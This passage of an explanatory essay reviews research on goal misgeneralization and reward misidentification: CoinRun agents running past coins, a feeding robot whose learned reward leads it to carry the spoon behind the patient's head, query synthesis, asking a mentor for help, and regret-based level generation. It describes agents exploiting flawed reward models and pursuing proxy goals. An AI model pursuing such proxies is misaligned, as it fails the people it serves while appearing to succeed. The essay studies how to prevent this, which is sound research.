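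Suppose A takes a coin halfway along the level and B runs past it to the end. The person prefers A with probability 0.99995 if they want the coin and 0.00005 if they want the end. A single answer changes the odds between the two goals by a factor of about 22,000.

### More answers about ordinary situations

In practice, the features often occur together almost every time but not always, so extra answers might still help. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested this with simulated robots. In Reacher, an arm has to touch a target with its tip. In Feeding, a robot brings food to a patient's mouth on a spoon, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a patient's arm. Instead of asking a person, they used each task's true reward function to answer every comparison correctly.

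The researchers recorded a trained robot while replacing anywhere from none to all of its actions with random ones. They trained a reward model, a network that predicts rewards, on comparisons of these recordings. A new robot then learned to maximise the predicted reward. The table shows how often it succeeded, compared with a robot trained on the true reward.

| Task | 780 comparisons | 7,140 comparisons | 52,326 comparisons | True reward |
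|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 4% | 5% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 6% | 44% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 0% | 0.3% | 1% | 97% |

With the most data, the reward models correctly predicted between 93% and 98% of comparisons they hadn't seen. These test comparisons came from the same kind of recordings, so they couldn't reveal the problem.

In Feeding, for example, the robot nearly always approached the patient from the front, so the rule "further back is better" predicted the answers about as well as "closer to the mouth is better". The new robot carried the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. The reward model gave this behaviour an average score of 277, compared with 124 for the robot that had learned from the true reward and fed the patient.

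More comparisons clearly helped in Feeding, but not enough. This may be partly because the researchers compared every recording with every other, so 40 recordings gave 780 comparisons and 324 gave 52,326. The number of comparisons grew 67-fold, but the number of recordings grew only eightfold, and new pairings of the same recordings don't show the spoon in any new positions.

The results were better in Half Cheetah, in which a simulated animal has to run. With 780 comparisons, the reward model scored the new robot's poor running higher than that of a robot trained on the true reward, but with 52,326 it ranked them correctly. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the task's simplicity, since the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the reward model received as an input.

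They also tried asking about the new robot's behavior. After each round of training, they took ten of its latest trajectories, compared them with each other and with the old recordings, and trained further on the answers. A robot that exploits a mistake in its reward model goes to the places where the mistake matters, so these comparisons should have included distinguishing cases. But after 50 rounds, the robots still performed poorly. This was a preliminary test, and the problem may be the training rather than the questions, but it suggests that a program can receive the right answers and fail to learn from them.

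### Finding the exceptions

If a few exceptions exist, a program can look for them instead of waiting for them to turn up. In the traffic experiments of Gupta and colleagues, for example, agents learned faster by concentrating on unusual recordings. The researchers repeated the experiment in a maze where the goal was in the top right corner in 6,000 recorded episodes and in a random place in another 200. Agents that concentrated on uncertain or surprising steps needed half as much training to match the best score of agents that sampled evenly. Both kinds of agent finished with similar scores when the goal was in a random place.

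The 200 episodes made this possible. If the goal had been in the corner in all 6,200 episodes, the program would have learned nothing about goals elsewhere, whatever order it studied the episodes in.

To measure uncertainty, Gupta and colleagues trained several networks on the same data and looked at how much their estimates differed. This worked well in the traffic world, where one group of exceptions, in which the yellow tile flashed but the driver rightly moved forward, fell in the 98th percentile for uncertainty. The recordings already contained the rewards for these steps, so the training data included some evidence that the tile was unreliable before the program searched for exceptions.

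A program choosing which questions to ask a person doesn't have the answers yet, which makes uncertainty a less reliable guide. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues, 2026) explains why, using a program that sorts photographs of birds into land birds and water birds. Most of its labelled photographs show land birds on land and water birds on water, so it learns to classify them by the background. It then confidently classifies an unlabelled photograph of a water bird on land as a land bird, so it doesn't ask about it. Instead, it uses its questions on photographs that it finds difficult but already classifies correctly.

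Their remedy uses the source of each photograph, such as the country or the camera. The program averages its uncertainty over the photographs from each source and queries a person about photographs from the sources with the highest averages. This made the program more accurate on the kinds of photograph it had handled worst. But the remedy requires sources that differ in how often the features occur together, and every CoinRun training level comes from the same generator.

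Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, found that standard methods of choosing questions often did no better than choosing them at random. In one of their six small grid tasks, an agent must cross a row of lava to reach a goal that is in the same place in 90% of the training layouts. Agents whose reward model learned from random comparisons earned an average return of 3.5 when the goal could be elsewhere. Two standard methods, which pick the comparisons expected to reduce uncertainty most, raised this to 3.6 and 4.7, but neither improvement was statistically significant.

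Their own method, IMPEC, reached 7.2. It picks one trajectory at a time and asks the person to compare the new one with others until it can be ranked among all the trajectories picked so far. If the person prefers A to B, and B already ranks above C, the program can record that A is better than C without asking, so each answer produces several comparisons. In another test, random questions needed ten times as much data to give equally consistent results. On the other five tasks, IMPEC's advantage over random questions could be due to chance.

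### Making up a case to ask about

None of these methods can produce a question about a case that isn't in the data. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that makes up its own cases, called ReQueST ("reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization").

They illustrate the idea with the trolley problem from moral philosophy, in which a train driver can divert the train to another track. In nearly every situation the driver meets, one track has nobody on it or diverting the train would put more people in danger. A consequentialist, who wants the fewest people harmed, and a deontologist, who refuses to divert the train towards anyone, would make the same choice in all of these situations. To find out which one the driver is, the program has to ask about a train heading for several people with one person on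 the other track.

ReQueST works as follows:

1. The program collects trajectories from the training environment, for instance by acting at random, and fits a generative model to them. For any trajectory τ, this model gives a probability p(τ), which depends on how common its starting state is and how plausibly each state follows from the one before.
2. Four neural networks, called an ensemble, learn to classify each step of a trajectory as good, unsafe or neutral. Each category has a fixed reward, and the reward model averages the networks' predictions. They start with a few demonstrations that the person has labelled.
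3. The program composes new trajectories to ask about.
4. The person labels every step of these trajectories, the networks train on the answers, and the program returns to step 3.
5. Once the person is satisfied with the reward model, an agent uses it to plan its actions.

In step 3, the program composes a separate trajectory for each of four objectives:

- **Uncertainty.** The four networks disagree about the labels as much as possible.
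- **High predicted reward.** The person can then correct the reward model if it overrates bad behaviour.
- **Low predicted reward.** This adds examples of unsafe behaviour, which are rare in ordinary data.
- **Novelty.** The trajectory is as different as possible from those the person has already labelled.

A program that pursued only these objectives might produce images that nobody could interpret. ReQueST therefore looks for the trajectory that maximises:

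J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

J(τ) measures how well the trajectory meets the objective. The second term is a penalty for unrealistic trajectories, and λ sets its strength.

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on handwritten digits, a navigation task and a car-racing game, using programs in place of the person. In the navigation task, an agent moves around a square with a goal and a trap. It starts in the corner far from the trap during training and in the corner near it during the test. Agents that asked only about places they had visited never learned about the trap, and fell into it in 75% of tests. ReQueST's reward model correctly classified every unsafe position, and its agent always avoided the trap. When the training and test environments were the same, however, ReQueST did no better than asking about real trajectories, and sometimes did worse.

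*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022) reports that ReQueST also works with real people in a more complex simulated world. The generative model learned from 160 hours of careful exploration by people, and the reward model from 10 hours of their feedback.

### Can the program separate features that it has only seen together?

ReQueST's generative model usually learns from the same environment as the agent. If the coin is at the end of every level, it appears nowhere else in the model's training data. ReQueST could only generate a question about a coin halfway along if the model could produce an image that differs from all its data in this way.

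The experiments don't test this, because the researchers gave the program what it needed to go beyond the training environment. In the digit task, the training environment contained only the digits 5 to 9 and the test environment only 0 to 4, but the generative model learned from all ten. In the navigation task, the researchers wrote the rules of movement themselves and set λ to zero. A position is two numbers, so the program could generate questions about any point in the square, including points the agent could not reach in a single step. The researchers expected the method to fail with the strictest penalty. In the racing game, each question began from a real state, and the training and test environments were the same.

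CoinRun would be harder for at least three reasons, and the first is the penalty. Reddy and colleagues used λ = 0.1 for the uncertainty questions in the digit task. Suppose we use the same value in CoinRun, and a trajectory with the coin halfway along is a million times less probable under the generative model than an ordinary one. Its penalty is then larger by 0.1 × ln(1,000,000), or about 1.4. Disagreement among the networks about three categories can add at most ln 3, or about 1.1, so the program would always choose an ordinary trajectory.

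A smaller λ would solve this, but the program might still be unable to generate the picture. For tasks with images, ReQueST compresses each image into a short list of numbers and searches over such lists. If the program stored the coin's position as a separate number, it could change that number alone. But a model trained only on levels with the coin at the end can reproduce every training image without such a number.

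The uncertainty objective might also fail to pick the right picture. Four networks that have all learned to reward the end of the level will make the same wrong prediction about a coin halfway along. Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues describe this mistake with the birds. The novelty objective has a better chance because it doesn't depend on the reward model, but a picture can be new in many other ways.

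ReQueST can therefore separate the features if somebody provides a generative model that can vary them independently. For CoinRun, the easiest model to provide would be the game's level generator, changed to let the program choose where the coin goes. But a designer who can do that could also put the agent in those levels and let it earn reward there.

### Asking for help in CoinRun

An agent could also wait to ask until it meets a level with the coin in a new place. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use the term "proxy-distinguishing" for a change from training levels that mostly don't distinguish the goals to deployment levels that mostly do. After such a change, nobody has to invent a level that distinguishes the goals, but the agent has to notice when it is in one.

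Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether a CoinRun agent would ask for help. They trained one agent in ordinary levels and another, which stood in for a human expert, in levels with the coin in random places. The first agent then played 1,000 levels of the second kind, and whenever it asked for help, the expert chose its next action.

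At first, the agent asked for help when it was unsure. The researchers tried five measures of uncertainty, such as whether the probability of the agent's most likely action fell below a threshold. With all five, the agent collected more coins than it did without help, even when it rarely asked. But it asked mostly at the far right wall, after it had run past the coin, and rarely when the coin came into view.

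Trinh and colleagues then used a program that detects unusual observations. It learned what ordinary levels look like, either from the images on the screen or from the agent's internal representation of them (the activity in the second-to-last layer of its network). The agent asked for help whenever an observation's strangeness score was high enough. This worked better than the five measures of uncertainty, especially when the program used the internal representation.

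An agent that asked the expert for help at random, with a fixed probability at every step, got clearly more coins than one that asked when it was unsure, and about as many as one that asked when something looked unusual. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests help because many of them come early in the level, when the expert can still guide the agent towards the coin.

To see how much better an agent could do, the researchers trained two controllers in levels with the coin in random places. At each step, a controller selected either the agent or the expert to act. The controller that received the screen image gave control to the expert in 11.4% of steps with a coin in view and in none of the other steps. The controller that received only the agent's internal representation gave control to the expert in 6.1% of steps with a coin in view and 13.4% of steps without one, mostly near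 ledges, where many of the coins happened to be. Both controllers got more coins than any other method, including the expert playing alone.

Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state probably doesn't represent the coin. The evidence is indirect. The second controller may have ignored information about the coin because ledges were a good enough guide. But the controller that saw the screen did learn to use the coin, and the critic that Langosco and colleagues examined hardly responded to the coin either. If the conclusion is right, better rules for when to ask won't help much as long as they rely on the agent's internal state.

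The agent also learned nothing from the expert's help. It followed the expert's choice for one step and then went back to its old policy, so it would run past the next coin unless it asked again. Trinh and colleagues suggest that future agents should learn from the help they receive.

### One answer about two candidate goals

In the paper *CoinRun*, Stuart Armstrong and colleagues at the company Aligned AI used a person's answer to change the agent's goal. After training in ordinary levels, their agent explored 50 levels with the coin in random places. It received no rewards there and only saved images of its first 50 steps in each level.

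The company's algorithm, ACE, compared these images with images from training, whose rewards were known. It produced two reward functions that fitted the training data, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. The program could then show a person an example of success under each and have them choose the correct one. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps with the chosen reward function, still without any real rewards.

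Armstrong and colleagues then tested four agents in levels with randomly placed coins:

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right, with random jumps | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| "Prudent" agent, without the answer | 65.42% |
| Agent with the person's answer | 71.70% |

An agent that only moves right runs into more than half of the coins, so 59.13% is a poor score. The prudent agent didn't know which reward function was correct and tried to maximise the average of the two. It scored 6.29 percentage points higher than the standard agent, and the person's answer added another 6.28. About half of the improvement came without any answer, although some of that may be due to extra training in the new kind of level, which the standard agent didn't get.

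The missing cases in this experiment came from the 50 new levels. These levels contained no rewards, but they showed the coin away from the end of the level, which was enough for the algorithm to distinguish two possible goals. The person only had to choose between them. Ordinary levels alone would have provided no images to show the person in which one goal was met and the other wasn't.

ACE is proprietary, so outsiders can't check how it finds the two reward functions or whether it would find them in a more complex game. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) reports a similar benefit from unlabelled examples with a different method, DIAL. A reward model had to pick the odd one out among five foods. In one set of training examples, four of the foods were fruits, so the food that wasn't a fruit was always the right answer. A model trained only on these examples did little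 better than chance when the four matching foods came from a different category. A model trained with DIAL was also given unlabelled examples from the new category, and it learned to pick the odd one out.

### When the person can't answer

Anybody can see which of two pictures shows the character getting the coin, but in harder tasks the person may not be able to judge the distinguishing case. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of an agent that learns from a human engineer to label code as correct or faulty. Even if all the engineer's labels are right, the agent might learn to predict either whether the code is correct or what the engineer would say.

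These two goals give different results only when the code has a fault that the engineer can't detect. If the agent asks about such a case, the engineer will give the wrong answer, and the agent will have evidence for the wrong goal. Asking the same engineer more questions can't solve this. Somebody would have to know about the fault in another way, for example because they had put it there themselves.

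### Asking about features and moving objects

In the methods so far, a person answers questions about whole situations, and the program has to work out which feature mattered. The person could also tell it directly. Tien and colleagues found that the robot in Reacher did much better when they removed features that had no effect on the true reward, such as how fast the arm was turning. They suggest asking people which features matter, where people know.

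In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) have a robot work out which features a person has neglected to teach. Suppose someone shows a robot how to carry a mug of coffee, carefully keeping it away from a laptop but paying little attention to how close it comes to people. The robot classes distance to the laptop as taught well, distance to people as neglected, and distance to an apple as irrelevant. It keeps what it has learned about the laptop and treats the preference about distance to people as unknown.

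The robot then shows the person two trajectories and asks which is better. It chooses the pair it expects to reduce its uncertainty most, and the two trajectories usually differ in the neglected feature. It can also tell the person what to pay attention to. In simulations, robots that first sorted the features learned rewards that scored 13% higher after five questions than rewards learned with a standard method. In a study with 12 people, both the sorting and the explanations improved what the robot learned, and the combination worked best.

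When the person in the simulations had neglected only one feature, explanations improved the results for the first few questions and then made them worse. A person who thinks only about the distance to people doesn't tell the robot how to weigh that against the distance to the laptop.

This method suits features that the robot can vary by moving differently. Merker and colleagues chose their questions from a bank of simulated trajectories, only some of which passed close to the person. No choice of movements would separate the coin from the end of a CoinRun level. The robot might not notice the problem, because it looks for features on which the demonstrations are inconsistent. Every demonstration of CoinRun would reach both the coin and the end, so both features would look well taught.

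When a robot can't separate features by moving, a person can change the scene. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, consider a robot arm that should avoid passing over a laptop with a cup beside it. If somebody pushes the arm away, it moves away from both objects, and the robot can't tell which one mattered. Ngui and colleagues therefore replay the same arm movement while the person moves objects until the movement is acceptable. If the person moves only the laptop, the laptop must have been the problem.

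They compared the two kinds of correction with four learning models. After corrections to the arm's movement, all four learned to avoid the area around both objects. After corrections to the scene, one learned to avoid the laptop in particular, two avoided too wide an area, and the fourth, an older model with too little information about the scene, never connected the problem with the laptop. The successful model received the position of the arm relative to each object as an input, so moving the laptop one way had the same effect as moving the arm the other way.

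Ngui and colleagues produced all the corrections themselves and have not yet studied how other people would use the method. The method also requires a scene that someone can rearrange. A person could rearrange a CoinRun level for the agent by dragging the coin to the middle, but only if the game's designer had made the coin movable.

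## How much variation in the training environment is enough

CoinRun's designer can change the level generator to make an intervention that the agent can't, do(coin position = halfway). This removes the arrow from the seed to the coin's position but keeps the arrows into the reward, so the agent still gets the reward for touching the coin.

For a program that fits a reward model, one changed level could be enough. From ordinary levels, the program can learn only that w_coin + w_end = 10. If the changed level has a coin halfway along and the character receives 10 for taking it, w_coin must be 10, so w_end must be 0.

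One unusual level among 100,000 is too few for an ordinary reinforcement learning agent, because training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high average return, and a single level hardly changes the average. The designer therefore has to decide how many levels to change and in what way.

### Moving the coin in some of the levels

Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained separate CoinRun agents with the coin in a random place in 0%, 1%, 2%, 5% or 10% of the levels. They then tested each agent in new levels where the coin was always in a random place. Their paper, *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, is an early version of the one Langosco and colleagues published in 2022.

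The researchers counted how often the character died or got stuck, and how often it missed the coin and went on to the end of the level. The second kind of failure, which is goal misgeneralization, became less common as the share of changed levels grew. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe 2% as enough to prevent it in this game, or about 2,000 levels in a training set of 100,000.

The 2022 version also varied how far the reward could move during training. In one maze game, the cheese lay within a region around the top right corner, and the researchers increased the size of this region from 1 to 16. An agent trained with the cheese always in the corner went to the corner and ignored cheese elsewhere. Agents trained with larger regions did this less often.

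Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment with a different training algorithm and a network with memory. An agent trained with the coin in the rightmost 20% of the level later coped with coins anywhere. They also made the coin invisible to test the original agent, which had trained only with coins at the end of the level. It scored almost the same as when the coin was visible, so the coins it collected were ones it happened to run into.

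In the first of these experiments, the coin was moved in only a few levels, but in those it could be anywhere. In Shah and colleagues' version, the coin always stayed near the end of the level, but it was not at the very end in about two thirds of the levels. Both worked, probably because an agent that ran right without looking for the coin lost reward often enough.

### Features that never vary

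It seems risky to skip this work and rely on the agent's built-in preferences to favour the right feature. In the maze with the yellow line, the agent followed colour over shape in most of its 102 trials. In the 2021 version, Koch and colleagues trained the agent on a yellow gem and then offered it a yellow star and a red gem. It went for the star every time, except when it got stuck in a corner.

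Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite tendency, with shape generally influencing agents' choices more than colour did. They trained agents in small mazes to reach an object with a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross. They then tested each agent in mazes with two objects, using all 276 pairs of 24 possible objects and running 100 episodes for each pair. Crosses had the strongest influence of any feature, and the colour black had the weakest.

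The two studies used different mazes, objects and lengths of training, so it is hard to say what reversed the preference. Brown and Young's agents were at least consistent. The researchers scored each object for each agent and predicted that the agent would usually pick the object with the higher score. This was correct for about 90% of the pairs they had not used to calculate the scores. A designer could therefore measure an agent's preferences after training, but would have trouble predicting them beforehand. If the intended goal is to collect gems of any colour, it is safer to vary the colour in training.

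### When a few distinguishing levels are too few

Abdel Sadek and colleagues give the most developed account of how much variation an agent needs. They use α for the share of distinguishing levels in training and β for the share in deployment. The difficult case is when α is close to zero and β is close to one.

The paper's definition of a distinguishing level includes a constant, C. In a C-distinguishing level, some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short of the best possible return under the intended goal by more than C. To keep the numbers simple, the paper scales returns to lie between 0 and 1.

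No training process finds the exact best policy, so the paper assumes that training finds some policy whose average return is within a small distance ε of the best. Its first theorem shows that if α ≤ ε, training could produce a policy that pursues the proxy goal perfectly in every level. In deployment, this policy's average return falls short of the best by more than βC.

The policy constructed in the proof loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level. Its average loss in training is therefore at most α, which is no more than ε. In deployment, it loses more than C in a share β of the levels.

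Suppose the best possible return is 0.9 in every level of the mouse's maze, and a mouse that always heads for the corner earns nothing when the cheese is elsewhere. If the cheese is elsewhere in one training level out of 1,000, this mouse's average return is only 0.0009 below the best possible. Training that stops once the average return is within 0.01 of the best could therefore produce this mouse. If the cheese is elsewhere in 90% of deployment levels, the same mouse's average return falls 0.81 below the best possible.

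A larger α makes this less likely, but the change is gradual. If the cheese is elsewhere in 2% of training levels, a mouse that always ignored it there would lose 0.018, enough for training to correct the behavior. But a mouse that ignored it in half of those levels would lose only 0.009. The table extends this example, assuming that the distinguishing levels in deployment are of the same kind as those in training.

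| Share of distinguishing levels in training (α) | Average training loss if the mouse always ignores the cheese | Largest possible deployment loss for a policy within 0.01 of the best in training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0009 | 0.81 |
| 1% | 0.009 | 0.81 |
| 2% | 0.018 | 0.45 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.45 | 0.018 |

From the third row on, the last column is ε × β/α. A designer can therefore reduce the risk by raising α or by training for longer, which should lower ε. But nobody knows ε for a real training run, because it depends on the return of the best possible policy.

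The theorem shows only that training can produce such a policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say that they leave out the algorithm's inductive biases. An algorithm biased towards cheese over corners could do well with a much smaller α.

### Choosing levels by regret

The proxy policy survives in this example because its failures are rare, so they hardly affect the average. A different training objective, minimax expected regret, judges each policy by its worst case. An opponent, called the adversary, looks at the agent's policy and picks the distribution of levels where its average regret is highest. The agent tries to make even that figure as small as possible:

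min over policies π of [max over level distributions Λ of regret(π, Λ)]

According to the second theorem, any policy within ε of the best value of this objective is also within ε of the best average return in deployment. This holds for any α and β, as long as the deployment levels are among those the adversary can choose.

If the agent can see the whole level, some policy is optimal in every level and so has zero regret, which is the best value of the objective. A policy within ε of that value has an average regret of at most ε under every distribution of levels, including the one in deployment. In the mouse example, the adversary would choose only levels with the cheese away from the corner, where the corner-seeking mouse would have a regret of 0.9, compared with the 0.01 allowed in training.

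Conversely, a policy that is within ε of the best return under every possible distribution of levels must be within ε of the minimax optimum. An imperfect adversary weakens the guarantee by the size of its error. If it can miss the worst case by up to 0.05, the agent's maximum loss in deployment rises from 0.01 to 0.06.

The guarantee is weaker when the agent can't see everything about the level. Suppose two mazes look identical but have the cheese behind different doors, and opening the wrong door ends the episode. No policy can do well in both, so even the best policy has an average regret of about 0.45 if the adversary picks the two equally often. Reducing regret below 0.45 in other mazes then doesn't improve the minimax objective, even in mazes where the agent can see the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that Beukman and colleagues' refinement of the objective could solve this.

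The researchers also tried training the agent in the levels where it scored lowest, but the adversary filled about 80% of its collection with mazes in which walls cut the mouse off from the cheese. Only about 18% of the ordinary training mazes were like this. No policy can earn anything in such a maze, so the agents learned little and did badly even with the cheese in the corner. Choosing levels by regret avoids this problem because the best possible return in an unsolvable maze is zero, so the regret is zero too.

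### Three grid worlds

To test the theory, Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three games in which a mouse moves around a 13-by-13 maze.

- **Cheese in the Corner.** The mouse gets a reward for reaching the cheese, which is in the top left corner in the non-distinguishing levels and anywhere in the others.
- **Cheese on a Dish.** The cheese lies on a dish in the non-distinguishing levels and usually apart from it in the others. Touching either one ends the episode, but only the cheese brings a reward.
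- **Keys and Chests.** This is a version of Langosco and colleagues' game. Levels with 3 keys and 10 chests are roughly non-distinguishing. Levels with 10 keys and 3 chests are mostly distinguishing, since collecting every key wastes time.

The experiments varied α, the share of training levels that distinguish the proxy goal from the intended one. Its values ranged from 0.00001 to 0.1, with 0 and 1 included for comparison. The simplest training method was domain randomization, which draws new levels from a fixed distribution throughout training. With this method, agents in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests pursued the proxy goal until about 10% of the training levels were distinguishing. In Cheese on a Dish, 1% was enough for agents to pursue the intended goal.

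These agents failed even though they had met distinguishing levels. In the two cheese games, they trained for 200 million steps, in runs of 128 steps. If each run used a new level, an agent with α at 1% saw more than 15,000 distinguishing levels. In Cheese in the Corner, that still wasn't enough for it to learn to go to the cheese.

Longer training helped a little in Cheese on a Dish. With α at 0.1%, the agents gradually stopped pursuing the dish after the first 200 million steps. At smaller values of α, the agents still performed worse after 1.5 billion steps than most of the regret-based methods did after 200 million.

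The threshold also depended on how the mouse saw the maze. Its input was a set of grids, each showing one kind of object. The researchers had put the dish in six identical grids and the cheese in only one, to make the dish easier to learn about. These extra copies made domain randomization much more likely to fail. When the dish also had only one grid, all the methods became fairly robust even at small values of α. The same maze and rewards can therefore need very different amounts of variation, so the 2% from CoinRun is not a safe rule for other games.

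A designer should keep the original levels when adding ones that distinguish the features, since more distinguishing levels are not always better. In Keys and Chests, agents that trained only on levels with many keys did worse when keys were scarce, because they had never seen such a level.

The order of training may matter too. Brown and Young trained some of their agents on one object and then on another. After the second stage, the agents still valued features of the first object, even those the second object lacked. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents learned to value the second object's new feature much less than they would have otherwise. For example, an agent trained on red crosses and then on red rings would value the ring shape less. Brown and Young changed the goal between stages, while a CoinRun designer would keep the goal and move the coin. But their results suggest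 that moving the coin from the start is better than correcting the agent later.

### How the level designers did

A real adversary can't examine every possible distribution of levels. Two existing programs approximate an adversary that could, and each keeps a collection of levels (4,096 in these experiments) where it estimates the agent's regret to be high.

The simpler program, robust prioritized level replay, alternates between estimating the agent's regret in new levels drawn from the training distribution and training the agent on levels from its collection. It keeps the levels with the highest estimates. The second program, ACCEL, also makes small random changes to the levels it has just used for training. If the agent's regret in a changed level is high enough, ACCEL adds that level to the collection. It can therefore turn one useful level into many similar ones.

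Both programs generally trained the agent on many more distinguishing levels than it would have seen by sampling at random from the training distribution. In Cheese in the Corner, every version of both programs prevented goal misgeneralization at an α of 1%, where domain randomization failed. The best version of ACCEL was robust in all three games at every positive α the researchers tried, down to one level in 100,000. The least robust regret-based method was a version of the simpler program. In the two cheese games, a training run with either program took about 80 minutes on one graphics processor, compared with 40 for domain randomization.

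The best version of ACCEL calculated regret using the exact maximum return for each level, which wouldn't be available in most real tasks. That maximum was found by working out the shortest path to the cheese, or by comparing 21,600 orders in which the mouse could collect keys and open chests.

A program that isn't told the best possible return in a level has to estimate it. The second method used the highest return the agent had ever earned in that level. Suppose the cheese is ten steps away, which makes the best return about 0.99, but the agent has always gone to the corner and never found the cheese. Its highest and latest returns are both zero, so the estimated regret is zero instead of about 0.99. The program may then discard a level that the agent needs to train on.

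Something like this seems to have gone wrong in Keys and Chests. Agents rarely earned a high return by luck when there were only three chests, so the estimates were too low. ACCEL did worse than domain randomization there, perhaps because it could edit levels, which let the bad estimates mislead it further.

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* describes misestimated regret as a basic challenge for the whole field. Exact regret is usually too hard to compute, and a bad estimate can make the program concentrate on levels where the agent did badly by chance. Researchers are still looking for better estimates, as in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026). That paper also restates the guarantee behind this work. Once neither the agent nor the level designer can improve by changing its strategy alone, the agent can solve every solvable level, provided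 the rewards meet certain conditions. In practice, training may stop well before that point.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested agents in one maze with the cheese in each of 122 positions. Agents trained with the better methods handled more of the positions, but some still failed at certain ones. Training had made the proxy goal less attractive but had not removed it entirely.

### When no training level separates the goals

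When α is exactly zero, an agent that pursues the proxy perfectly has no regret in any training level, so a program that ranks levels by regret cannot single any out. The simpler program can only replay levels drawn from the generator. ACCEL can edit levels, but in the main experiments its edits only added or removed walls or moved the mouse, the keys or the chests. They never moved the cheese away from the corner or off the dish, or changed the number of keys and chests.

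*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves a general version of this limit for two goals that have the same optimal policies under every training distribution but conflict badly in some other environment. Even if a training method reliably produces a capable agent that is optimal in training, that agent may pursue the wrong goal in the other environment.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues then changed how ACCEL edits levels. In one version, the last of the twelve edits to each level put the cheese in a random place. This version filled its collection with distinguishing levels even when α was zero, and it prevented goal misgeneralization. In the cheese games, it did so even without the exact regret.

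In another version, the edit moved the cheese away from the corner with probability α and otherwise put it back in the corner. This version did worse than the original, which never moved the cheese. The original could copy a rare distinguishing level and change its walls, while the new version usually turned such a level back into an ordinary one. When α was zero, the new version could never produce a distinguishing level.

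Searching for levels is therefore limited in much the same way as the agent's own exploration. An agent can find unusual states only among those it can reach, and ACCEL can find unusual levels only among those its generator and edits can produce. Neither search can find a moved coin if no available step moves it, though a designer can add such a step.

### Which features should vary?

CoinRun's levels already vary widely in their platforms, pits and monsters. Koch and colleagues note that an agent needs this variety because it otherwise tends to memorize a sequence of actions. But even two million arrangements of obstacles don't help the agent separate the coin from its location if the coin never moves. The variety may even make goal misgeneralization easier to produce, because the agent has to be competent in new levels before it can pursue the wrong goal there.

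Shah and colleagues found a similar problem in a language model called Gopher. They showed it ten examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3 by asking the user for the value of each unknown. Every example had exactly two unknowns. The model handled expressions with one or three unknowns, but when an expression had none, it still asked a question before answering, such as what the value of 6 was. The examples varied the letters and numbers, but none could be answered without asking a question.

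Sometimes a designer can create the missing cases by making episodes longer, without adding new objects. In another of their experiments, an agent collected apples while monsters chased it, and could pick up shields that each destroyed one monster before being used up. In training episodes of 25 steps, monsters were nearly always present. In a test of 200 steps, the agent kept collecting shields after it had destroyed all the monsters, and collected fewer apples as a result. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps had experienced the environment without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on episodes of 200 steps.

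The designer's job would be fairly easy with a list of suspicious features. Suppose 20 features always accompany the coin, and the designer removes each one independently in half of the new levels. After ten levels, the chance that at least one feature has appeared in all of them is only about 2%. Writing the list is harder. Shah and colleagues give the example of an assistant that arranged a woman's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic and learned to book restaurants, when it should have learned to arrange whatever she preferred. Its designers would have had to think of varying whether there was a pandemic. Shah and colleagues consider the main difficulty with this remedy to be the need to anticipate every relevant kind of variation.

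Regret-based methods reduce this burden because the designer doesn't have to know the proxy goal in advance. If random edits can change everything that might matter, the method can identify which changes lead to high regret. But the designer still chooses what the edits can change. If the edits can only move walls, mice and cheese, they will never reveal that the agent's goal depends on the colour of the cheese.

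### Rewards in the new levels

Moving the coin helps only if the reward stays correct when it moves. In CoinRun it does, because the code gives a reward for touching the coin, wherever it is. But a programmer who knew that the coin was always at the end might have written code that checks whether the character has reached the end. That code would give the right reward in every ordinary level. With the coin moved, it would reward the agent for running past the coin, so more variation would only strengthen the wrong goal.

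Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable in distinguishing levels, but they acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in these unusual cases. A regret-based program could make the mistake worse, because if faulty code offered a large reward that the agent hadn't yet learned to collect, the agent's regret in that level would be high and the program would use the level more often. The researchers suggest that future methods could treat the goal as uncertain in rare levels and encourage safe behaviour there.

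The designer also has to be able to build the levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect that designers often can, using simulators or learned models that generate environments. A simulator works well for a game or a robot arm. A learned model may have the same gap as ReQueST's if all its training data came from ordinary levels. For an assistant that deals with people, a designer might be able to simulate a pandemic in a conversation, but would find it hard to check that the simulated people behave like real ones.

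### Choosing where an episode starts

Changing a level generator can be a lot of work. Choosing the state in which an episode begins is often much easier, since most simulators need a starting state anyway. Pfrommer and colleagues choose starting states to help a program that learns by imitation.

To find misleading features such as the brake light, a designer can set the starting physical state at random. Without this change, a hidden seed sets both that state and what the learner observes, so a recording might begin with a pedestrian in the road and the brake light already on. When the starting state is random, the seed no longer affects it, and the light in the first image is unrelated to whether there is a pedestrian.

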